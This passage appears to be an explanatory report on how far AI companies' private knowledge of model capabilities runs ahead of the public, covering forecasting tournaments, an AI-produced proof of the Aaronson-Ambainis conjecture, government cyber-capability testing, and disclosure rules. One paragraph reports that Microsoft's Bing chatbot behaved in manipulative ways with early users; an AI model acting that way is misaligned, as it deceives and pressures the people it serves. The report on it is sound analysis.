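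Users can also report discoveries that turn out to be wrong. In September 2026 Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 appeared to have solved the Cyphral Distich, two lines of 32 numbers each at the end of a book by Urquhart. The puzzle was about 370 years old, and the journal *Notes and Queries* had posed it to readers in 1899. But a commenter on *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, linked to a claimed refutation. Because the puzzle has only 64 numbers, a solver who can invent the rule may find more than one message that seems to fit. Church's longer letter is easier to check against history because it describes the positions of French and allied troops.

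### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

On 6 November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a discovery that is much easier to verify, a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. PSI's own research system produced the proof using copies of an Anthropic model that was not available to the public.

The conjecture is about yes-or-no questions on random data. If a quantum computer reads the data T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the data's bits, of degree at most 2T. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example with four bits:

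f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ changes the value by 0.5, more than flipping any other bit. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that every such polynomial whose value varies appreciably has at least one bit with substantial influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can then read the most influential bit, then the next, until the value barely depends on the rest. So it can estimate the quantum computer's answer for most random data without exponentially more reads. Swayne (2026) explains in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the theorem limits reads, not total computing time.

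PSI's system produced a complete proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Four Stanford-linked researchers who had proved a special case in August have since reviewed it.

PSI was partly an insider, because it had access to a model the public couldn't use. It is unclear whether Anthropic had already tried the conjecture. The company knew that its unreleased models could produce new mathematics, because it had published the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis in August. So PSI didn't reveal to Anthropic that Claude could do research mathematics, though it may well have revealed that Claude could settle this conjecture.

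How much Anthropic could have learned from its own tests depends on what PSI's system contributed. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he didn't know how much of the proof was due to that system rather than the model. If a simple prompt would have been enough, Anthropic could have found the proof just by asking the model for it. If PSI's software was essential, Anthropic could have tried the problem without it, failed, and wrongly concluded that the model couldn't solve it.

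Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another central problem in theoretical computer science. Aaronson was surprised that his own conjecture was missing. "Surely they tried it," he wrote, and he wondered whether it was so much harder than the problems OpenAI's model had solved. For most problems, OpenAI gave its model a single prompt, whereas PSI's system worked for days. But the two companies used different models, so the comparison can't show whether working longer made the difference.

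Aaronson had always expected the conjecture to be true and thinks people would very likely have proved it given some more years, so he was surprised mainly by when the proof came. Users, like developers, can also delay disclosing a discovery. PSI told Aaronson about the proof several weeks before the public learned of it, and he kept it secret.

### Can any test rule out a surprise?

Bowman's mystery-box argument applies to testing as well as forecasting. If months of public use can reveal what the developer's tests missed, as happened with GPT-3, then no known evaluation can rule out such a surprise. Bowman also gives an example that concerns behavior more than ability. Microsoft tested its Bing chatbot extensively before launching it in February 2023, but it behaved in bizarre and manipulative ways, which early users discovered within about a week, according to The Washington Post. Microsoft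 issued an update to improve long conversations, but 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, so tests that resembled typical use could easily have missed the problem.

Simple statistics also support Bowman's argument. If a model fails a task in all 300 of its attempts, testers can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is below about 1 percent. But a model with a true success rate of 0.5 percent still has a 22 percent chance of failing all 300, and users who make 10,000 attempts should expect about 50 successes. Amodei's million users are useful partly because they make so many attempts. The calculation also assumes that the testers chose the right task and a good prompt. If they didn't, even a million failures would be weak evidence about what the model could do with better ones.

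Bowman's argument is strongest for abilities that nobody has named, because no list of tests can be shown to be complete. It is weaker for a named ability such as writing software exploits, which a company can test by giving the model tools, extra training and many attempts, then leaving a margin for techniques that people may invent later. If the model still falls far short of expert level, a sudden leap to that level soon after release is unlikely. The margin would have to be large, given the gains Davidson and colleagues found, and it would be hardest to set for reasoning tasks, where Zhang and colleagues found that the upper limit on performance kept moving.

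Companies test far more thoroughly than they did in 2023, including on checkpoints during training, but they still make mistakes in elicitation. For example, a software bug limited the working memory of Anthropic's models. Incidents during security tests in 2026 also revealed things about models that their developers' own evaluations had not shown.

A company can disclose only the abilities it has found. Even if OpenAI had published every test it ran on GPT-3 before release, nobody would have learned about chain-of-thought prompting from those tests. A company can also report which tasks it tested, what tools and prompts it used, and how many attempts it allowed. Outsiders could then see which abilities the company had not looked for, and which negative results came from only a brief search.

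## Forecasts made in advance by experts, forecasters and government testers

There are few dated forecasts from insiders but many from people who had only public information. If private information improves forecasts, people who have it should be more accurate on the same questions.

A forecaster's surprise can be measured in bits. If the forecaster gave an event a probability p and it happened, the surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. That is one bit for a 50 percent event, two for a 25 percent event, and about five for a 3 percent event.

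### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known outcomes when the institute assessed them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what AI systems actually achieved:

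| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The olympiad result was a surprise of 3.5 bits for the experts and 5.4 bits for the superforecasters. A single unlikely result could be bad luck, but both groups thought all four results unlikely. The four mistakes are related, though, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. The participants also overestimated progress in at least one other technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

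Across all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that simply extended the current trend. The median forecasts were much more accurate than individual ones, but they didn't beat the formula either. This doesn't prove that a trend line would have predicted the AI results, because the questions also covered weapons and climate technology, and the formula benefited from slow-moving quantities and rare events that didn't happen. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither materially changed the other's views on the long-run threats.

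The experts gave higher probabilities to all four AI results, which might suggest that knowing the field helps. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in an earlier contest, which began in 2021, AI experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. The forecasters expected the best MATH score to reach 12.7 percent by June 2022, and many considered anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely. Forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023.

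### Odds on olympiad gold

In November 2021, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave odds on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* required the AI to win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, within the contest's time limits, and to have been built before that contest. Christiano put the chance at 8 percent after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky, who had done less research, put it at 16 percent or higher.

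Christiano also calculated beforehand how much the result should count. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so he would get one bit of credit if it happened. If it didn't, Christiano would get only about an eighth of a bit, since he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky 84. Yudkowsky won, but one bit is weak evidence about whose view of AI was better, and neither man had thought gold likely.

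Christiano could not have avoided this error by extrapolating a trend because, as he noted, there was almost none. He did foresee that luck would matter, since an AI with four tries might get an unusually easy set of problems in one of them. The 2025 contest had only one very hard problem, which made it easier than most.

In the discussion, a commenter claimed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16 percent, even without inside knowledge of current projects. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would be closer to his own number. Neither had survey data. If both were right, practitioners could forecast this question better than academics without inside knowledge.

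By 2025, three more years of public evidence, including Google's silver medal the year before, had removed most of the surprise. On the betting site Manifold, the market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* put the chance of gold at 77 percent when 52 people had traded, and at 38 percent in a later snapshot, with 318 traders. Someone who believed the lower figure would have had 1.4 bits of surprise in July, compared with the superforecasters' 5.4 bits.

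Traders could also bet on whether public models would win. The answer to *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal on it?* was no. In *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal performance*, a market with only nine traders, the price was 12 percent. People who doubted the public models were right, but they couldn't judge the unreleased systems, and some may have taken the companies' silence as a bad sign. Employees outside the project didn't necessarily do better. The OpenAI researcher who offered two-to-one odds against gold was more doubtful than the traders at either price.

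The wording of a bet can matter as much as the ability in question. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a market with a trading volume of $1 million, would pay out only if one of two named AI competitions reported a win. Late trades priced "yes" at a tenth of a cent. Those traders were betting on what two organizations would announce, so the price was a badly misleading guide to AI's mathematical ability.

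### A survey of progress in 2025

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict several measures of AI progress for the end of the following year, and 421 responded. Epoch AI's analysis compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
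| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

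The forecasters were nearly exact on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. They had to look only a year ahead, and an OpenAI announcement helped some of them. While the survey was open, the company announced its o3 model, months before releasing it. The announcement raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent, and AI Digest updated the reference scores a few weeks later. A forecast of 40 percent is much less impressive from someone who already knew about the 24 percent score, but this also shows how an early announcement can prevent outsiders from being surprised later.

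Among the tests, the forecasts were furthest off for Cybench, which measures hacking ability. Few respondents explained their forecasts, but Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the error in the explanations it had. Some respondents reasoned from the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend in its scores. Many also thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Their forecasts were therefore partly about what companies would publish, so a low forecast didn't necessarily mean they expected a weak model.

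They made a similar mistake about biology. The median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did in July 2025. Many doubted that a model could meaningfully help non-experts. Anyone who answered in December 2024 did so before OpenAI's public warning in February 2025 and without the test results behind it. OpenAI chose the high rating as a precaution, so respondents had to predict the company's caution as well as its model's ability.

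Revenue was the biggest surprise. Forecasts were too low partly because they started from an outdated figure, as the three companies' annualized revenue was about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But even tripling that, as the more optimistic respondents expected, would have brought it to only $19.2 billion. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who placed third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

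AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Those respondents were no more accurate than the ones who expected such machines later, which suggests that optimism does not explain the group's good forecasts.

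### The expert panel, 2025 and 2026

A more carefully chosen group predicted near-term progress less accurately. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025, includes 339 experts, among them highly cited scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. It also surveys superforecasters and the public. Most of its questions concern 2030 or later, but AI progress has already exceeded several forecasts.

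In late 2025, the panel predicted scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out there that the test had only 15 hard problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The 2026 forecast equaled about two problems, so GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast five years early by solving about three more problems than the experts had expected for 2026.

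The panel's forecast of time horizons is a cleaner test. In a survey open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest software task that a model would complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that on 8 May METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced the model before the survey opened, so the ability already existed when many of the panelists made their forecasts.

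The experts could have done better with public data. METR's published results implied that this time horizon had been doubling about every 4.2 months since late 2024, even without Mythos Preview. At that rate, the record would have doubled twice in the roughly 8.4 months from late April to the end of December, rising from 1.5 to 6 hours. The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours corresponded to a doubling time of about seven months. There may have been reasons to expect a slowdown, but anyone could have seen without inside information that 3.4 hours was below the trend.

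The experts' forecast about mathematics also turned out to be cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over the years to 2040, that is about 6 percent a year. OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem came about a year after the forecast. The experts probably expected the yearly chance to rise over time, so they would have given such an early solution an even lower chance. They also disagreed widely, with a quarter of them giving more than 81 percent for 2040 and another quarter giving less than 30 percent.

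The panelists have since raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, and the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

### Do people inside AI companies forecast better?

Murphy and colleagues found that forecasts differed little between the computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists on the panel, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. The experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed with each other, but the public expected slower progress. The median member of the public predicted that AI would score 50 percent on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median expert predicted 75 percent.

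These comparisons measure beliefs rather than accuracy, and they don't separate people with unpublished test results from other industry professionals. Employees bound by confidentiality may also decline to take part in a survey or give deliberately uninformative answers. Private information about the next model helps most with predicting the next few months and much less with predicting 2040, so industry professionals would probably resemble other experts on long-range questions even if some of them have such information.

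Murphy and colleagues contrast their expert panel's forecasts with those of AI company heads who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert assigned 23 percent to the "rapid" progress scenario, the one closest to some of those predictions. The question asked what the panelists would say in 2030, so this figure is not a direct estimate of the chance of rapid progress. After critics pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

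*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) comes closest to comparing these groups' accuracy. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had underestimated progress, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a leader said something would happen in six months, a good guess would have been six to eighteen months.

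Prominent forecasters look much worse on the website AI Forecast Ledger. By September 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the "loudest public predictions" about AI, and four had missed. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Amodei's was about how much code AI would write. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. This record doesn't contradict Todd's conclusion. Under a strict deadline, a prediction that comes true six months late counts as a miss, the same as one that never comes true. The loudest predictions are also likely to be the boldest, and five cases are too few to say much about anyone.

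None of these studies tests whether inside information improves accuracy. Company leaders could have done well in Todd's comparison simply because they are optimists and progress was fast. The same optimism would have made their forecasts less accurate if progress had been slow. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to found or join AI companies, and once there they have investors and recruits to impress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection bias, anchoring and question framing among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

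A better test would include models that fell short of expectations, such as Orion. If insiders were relying on private results, they should have lowered their forecasts before such a model disappointed, while outside optimists kept theirs high. Researchers would also need to ask both groups the same short-term questions on the same day and keep the answers confidential, so that nobody tailored a forecast to an audience.

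### A government tester with early access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) falls between these groups. Companies give it models before release, so it can measure abilities that the public can't yet see. It also publishes its trend estimates, so outsiders can see when they turn out to be wrong.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how the institute tracks AI models' hacking skills. Its staff estimate how long each task in a set would take a human expert, and have timed experts on more than a third of the tasks. They then calculate the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

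In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, a length of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. AISI made the February estimate internally, so outside forecasters may have kept using the older figure for a time after the testers knew it was out of date.

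Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI couldn't say by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five, even though AISI had limited both to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. The earlier trend was fairly stable, with a doubling time that stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. But AISI was unsure whether the two new models were an isolated break from that trend or the start of a faster one.

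AISI's testers also underestimated Mythos Preview after they began testing it, because their first report covered the weaker early checkpoint. The newer version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. It also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI concluded that abilities can jump between versions of the same model. Someone who followed only model names and release dates would have missed this jump.

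Early access therefore let AISI measure models sooner but not forecast reliably, because predicting what the next checkpoint can do requires knowing what the company has changed in training. An Anthropic employee who relied on the trend in the company's own capability index would have made the same kind of error.

### Missed trends and missing data

Forecasters can be wrong because they ignore a public trend or because they lack private data, and the two causes produce different errors. Forecasters who ignore a trend will usually be wrong in the same direction on many questions, and a simple line through the public data would have been more accurate. The median expert's forecast of time horizons in April 2026 seems to fit this pattern. More disclosure would have helped those panelists little, since they already had the data they needed.

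When forecasters are wrong because they lack private data, the trend line is wrong too. The errors cluster around particular unreleased models or new training methods. They can go in either direction, since outsiders may expect a big improvement from a model that insiders already know is disappointing. Someone who has seen the test results should forecast much more accurately. The 2025 olympiad fits this description. Traders who doubted the public models were right about those models but could not examine OpenAI's unreleased one.

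Real forecasts are harder to sort because the public record is poor. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the data. It found that new versions of a test didn't always keep the same scale, that testing procedures changed, and that many results depended on a few sources. An outsider who extends a trend carefully can still be wrong because the first and last scores measured different things.

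The advantage insiders have also depends on how far ahead they are forecasting. A superforecaster who gave olympiad gold a 2.3 percent chance in 2022 lacked OpenAI's private data, but the relevant data didn't exist yet. An OpenAI employee could have known more about the company's plans and small experiments at the time, but the ideas behind its winning model came together only about six months before the contest. By June 2025, a few employees had test results that could have changed the odds considerably.

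## How many months insiders are ahead of the public

The disclosure lag is the time between when a developer learns of a model's ability and when the public does. Companies rarely publish the date they learned of an ability, so outsiders have to count from an event they can date, such as the end of pretraining, a press leak or the first day of internal use. The end date is also ambiguous, because a company may publish a model's test results months before it lets people use the model, or may never release it.

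### Three dated cases

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Buck Shlegeris. It released the model on 14 March 2023, but public accounts say only that pretraining ended in August 2022, so the interval could be anywhere from about six and a half to seven and a half months. OpenAI still had to train the model to follow instructions and then test it, so its staff learned what GPT-4 could do gradually over that period. They could probably tell fairly early that the model was more intelligent than people expected, which Shlegeris says he would have liked to know.

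Shlegeris counts ten months for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, from the first reports of an OpenAI project called Q* in November 2023 to o1's release in September 2024. Because the count starts with a leak, ten months is the minimum time OpenAI had known about the project by then. But outsiders can't tell how much of o1's ability existed when the reports came out. Anyone who believed the reports also had a hint well before the release.

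The dates for Claude Mythos Preview are the most reliable, because both come from Anthropic. Insiders were 42 days ahead, counting from wider internal use on 24 February 2026 to the system card on 7 April. However, some staff knew the model was strong before 24 February, and a leak revealed its existence before 7 April.

Those 42 days cover only the time the test results stayed private. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, put the public's wait for the model at "4 months and counting". Similarly, OpenAI announced its olympiad model's gold-level score in July 2025, but *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) noted that people would not be able to use the model for months.

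Vague wording can change an estimate of the lag by months. In January 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024. Depending on which version and which stage of training he meant, the company had the model for two to nine months before releasing it.

These cases can't establish a typical lag, because Shlegeris chose GPT-4 and o1 as big examples of what insiders knew early. A routine update may reach the public much faster.

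### A crystal ball worth 2.5 months

Shlegeris has also estimated the overall value of inside information. He thinks a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with access to its private information, would be as useful for making AI go well as a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise know in about 2.5 months. Company employees he asked gave a similar median answer.

He has several reasons for such a low number. Competition pushes companies to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months when it was well ahead, but he doubts it could do the same with a leading model now. Employees also have to wait for most news about rival companies, as he does. Much of what they know becomes public too. Models anyone can download are not far behind the private ones, and researchers can learn about many aspects of training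 from them.

The estimate covers more than abilities. Shlegeris thinks the most important inside information is about how companies train models to behave safely and prevent misuse, and he ranks early knowledge of abilities second. Someone who cared only about the next model's test scores might choose a different number. Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months was only about abilities.

Insiders can also learn early that something won't work. Shlegeris believes OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains.

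The 2.5-month figure is one informed person's guess, and he says he isn't very sure of it. He talks to company researchers all the time, so he already knows things most outsiders don't. A legislator or a journalist would probably gain more from a job inside a company than he would. He apparently wrote the estimate in spring 2026, before that year's later delays in releasing models.

### From months to ability

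The faster models improve, the more ability a given lag hides. METR tracks improvement with time horizons, here the length of tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If insiders are m months ahead at that rate, their best model's time horizon is 2^(m/3.6) times that of the best publicly known model.

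The older lags came when progress was slower. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Using 210 days for GPT-4 and 185 for o1 gives smaller factors:

| Case | Lag | Factor at the rate of the time | Factor at the November 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 42 days | 1.3 | 1.3 |
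| Shlegeris's estimate | 2.5 months | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 | 7 months | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Q* to o1 | 10 months | 3.1 | 6.9 |

The two factors for each 2026 case are the same because *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an earlier METR update, had already put progress at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

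Insiders' seven-month lead on GPT-4 was worth about one doubling of time horizons, which now takes roughly half as long. Their ten-month lead on o1 was worth about as much progress as a six-month lead would be today. If progress sped up until horizons doubled every 1.8 months, a 2.5-month lead would mean horizons 2.6 times as long as those of public models, instead of 1.6 times at the current pace. A company could therefore get further ahead of the public in ability without changing its release schedule. Shlegeris makes the same point about his own estimate, warning that two months of information could come to mean far more.

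The doubling time is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10 percent error in the doubling time would put the factor for a seven-month lag between 3.4 and 4.5.

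These factors may not apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. If Naam is right, a lag of 2.5 months corresponds to a smaller gain in practical usefulness than the factor of 1.6 suggests.

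An average rate can also badly misrepresent a single model. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Anthropic made half a year's normal progress in the two months before Mythos Preview. The model was about seven months ahead of the public trend at hacking. The 42 days of silence therefore hid much more progress than a factor of 1.3 suggests, whereas the same delay before a disappointing model such as Orion would have hidden very little.

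### Murati's assurance and the Axios report

In mid-2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Fortune that the models in OpenAI's labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. She presented this small gap as an advantage because people can get a feel for the technology's abilities and risks and prepare for more advanced AI (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Some outsiders treated Murati's remark as a forecast. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* inferred that a significant improvement was unlikely in the near future, and the critic Gary Marcus took the remark as confirmation that progress from scaling had plateaued. OpenAI released o1 that September. By Shlegeris's count, the company had kept it secret for ten months, more than half of which had passed when Murati spoke. Her remark was a poor guide to the next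 release, but it could have been sincere. She may have meant OpenAI's models in general, or o1 may not yet have been impressive.

By November 2026, insiders were describing a much larger gap. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, drew on more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models internal, while others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources also said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies. If so, these insiders knew about the new capabilities well before the public but had not foreseen them.

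The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. Employees who want their companies to slow down also have a reason to stress the danger. But unreleased models had produced that autumn's mathematical results, many of which outsiders could check, so the claim doesn't depend only on the sources' word.

### What Anthropic's internal models reveal

A chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) allows a rough measurement for one company. It plots internal models by the date when most employees could use them, alongside public models. Jacob Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses the chart to compare the best internal and public models on each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index.

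Scores rose by about 2.5 points across the models Anthropic released between June and September, a period of a little under three months. At that pace, a 5-point gap would be nearly six months of progress. The conversion is crude because the uncertainty interval around each model's score is wider than the gap, and an average doesn't show whether the gap grew during the period. It also measures a gap in access rather than knowledge, since Anthropic published Mythos Preview's test results in April and outsiders knew about much of the ability they couldn't use.

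The internal models also changed the apparent trend. In September, Anthropic had concluded from its released models that the Mythos Preview jump was a one-time event. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that view is defensible only if the internal models are left out. METR's main finding, as Cotra (2026) summarizes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, is that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR attributes most of the continuing speedup to AI's help with research.

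According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. They are outsiders who study AI progress professionally, and they still underestimated it until Anthropic gave them access. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The public still can't see that evidence.

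Even when outsiders can use the same model, insiders may get more out of it. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that companies run their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than ordinary users. The estimate is rough, but extra compute is one way to elicit a model's abilities, so employees may see some that customers never do.

### AI-assisted research and secrecy

In 2025, several researchers predicted that companies would start keeping their best models to themselves. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argued that a model able to do AI research would help the leading company extend its lead, giving it a reason to cut back on public releases. They thought some advanced systems might never be used outside the companies that built them. Delaney and Acharya asked why a company would sell an automated researcher that could help its competitors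 catch up.

Cotra's calculation suggests how valuable such a tool may already be. Progress comes from computing power and better methods, and finding better methods takes both experiments and labor. For AI to double overall progress, she reasons, it must speed up the discovery of better methods two- to threefold, and researchers' labor by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Because good ideas get harder to find, she guesses that labor may now need to speed up about tenfold. Her estimate relies on a simple model in which labor and experiments matter about equally, and she calls it very uncertain. It is close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report from using internal models. A company with that kind of advantage would lose some of it by letting competitors use the same model.

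Releasing a model also takes work that doesn't help a company's own research. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists safeguards against misuse, arrangements with cloud providers, legal review and training the model in skills such as designing slides. He also expects companies to fear a public or government backlash if each release threatens more jobs. He therefore expects the gap to grow in months and in ability.

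Shlegeris, by contrast, expects competition to shorten release delays in the near term, because customers can go to a rival if a company holds back a strong model. He expects this pressure to weaken if one company pulls far ahead, and thinks the leader will then become increasingly opaque. The forecasts therefore differ mainly on whether AI-assisted research has already changed companies' incentives.

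The delays in 2026 had another cause, safety, which none of these arguments depends on. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House it would delay GPT-6 Astra. People outside OpenAI were using the model by October, so the wait was short compared with GPT-4's. The public also learned about its hacking skills before its release, because OpenAI gave them as the reason for the delay. A safety delay can therefore shorten the disclosure lag even though it lengthens the wait for the model. *Beware delaying public deployment* still warns that such delays may do harm by widening the gap between internal and public models, unless the company also slows development.

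OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither company disputed that the unreleased models are far ahead. Patel goes further than Anthropic and argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor.

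## Whether disclosure rules could close the gap

In 2025 the European Union, California and New York adopted rules that require the largest AI developers to tell officials more about their models. The rules are mainly meant to prevent disasters, so they mostly cover risks. The EU also requires a general description of each model's abilities, but an ability that poses no serious risk may get little or no attention. How far the rules can prevent surprises depends on what companies have to report, how often, and who can read the reports.

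### What developers must tell, to whom and when

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply. In February 2026 it had 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

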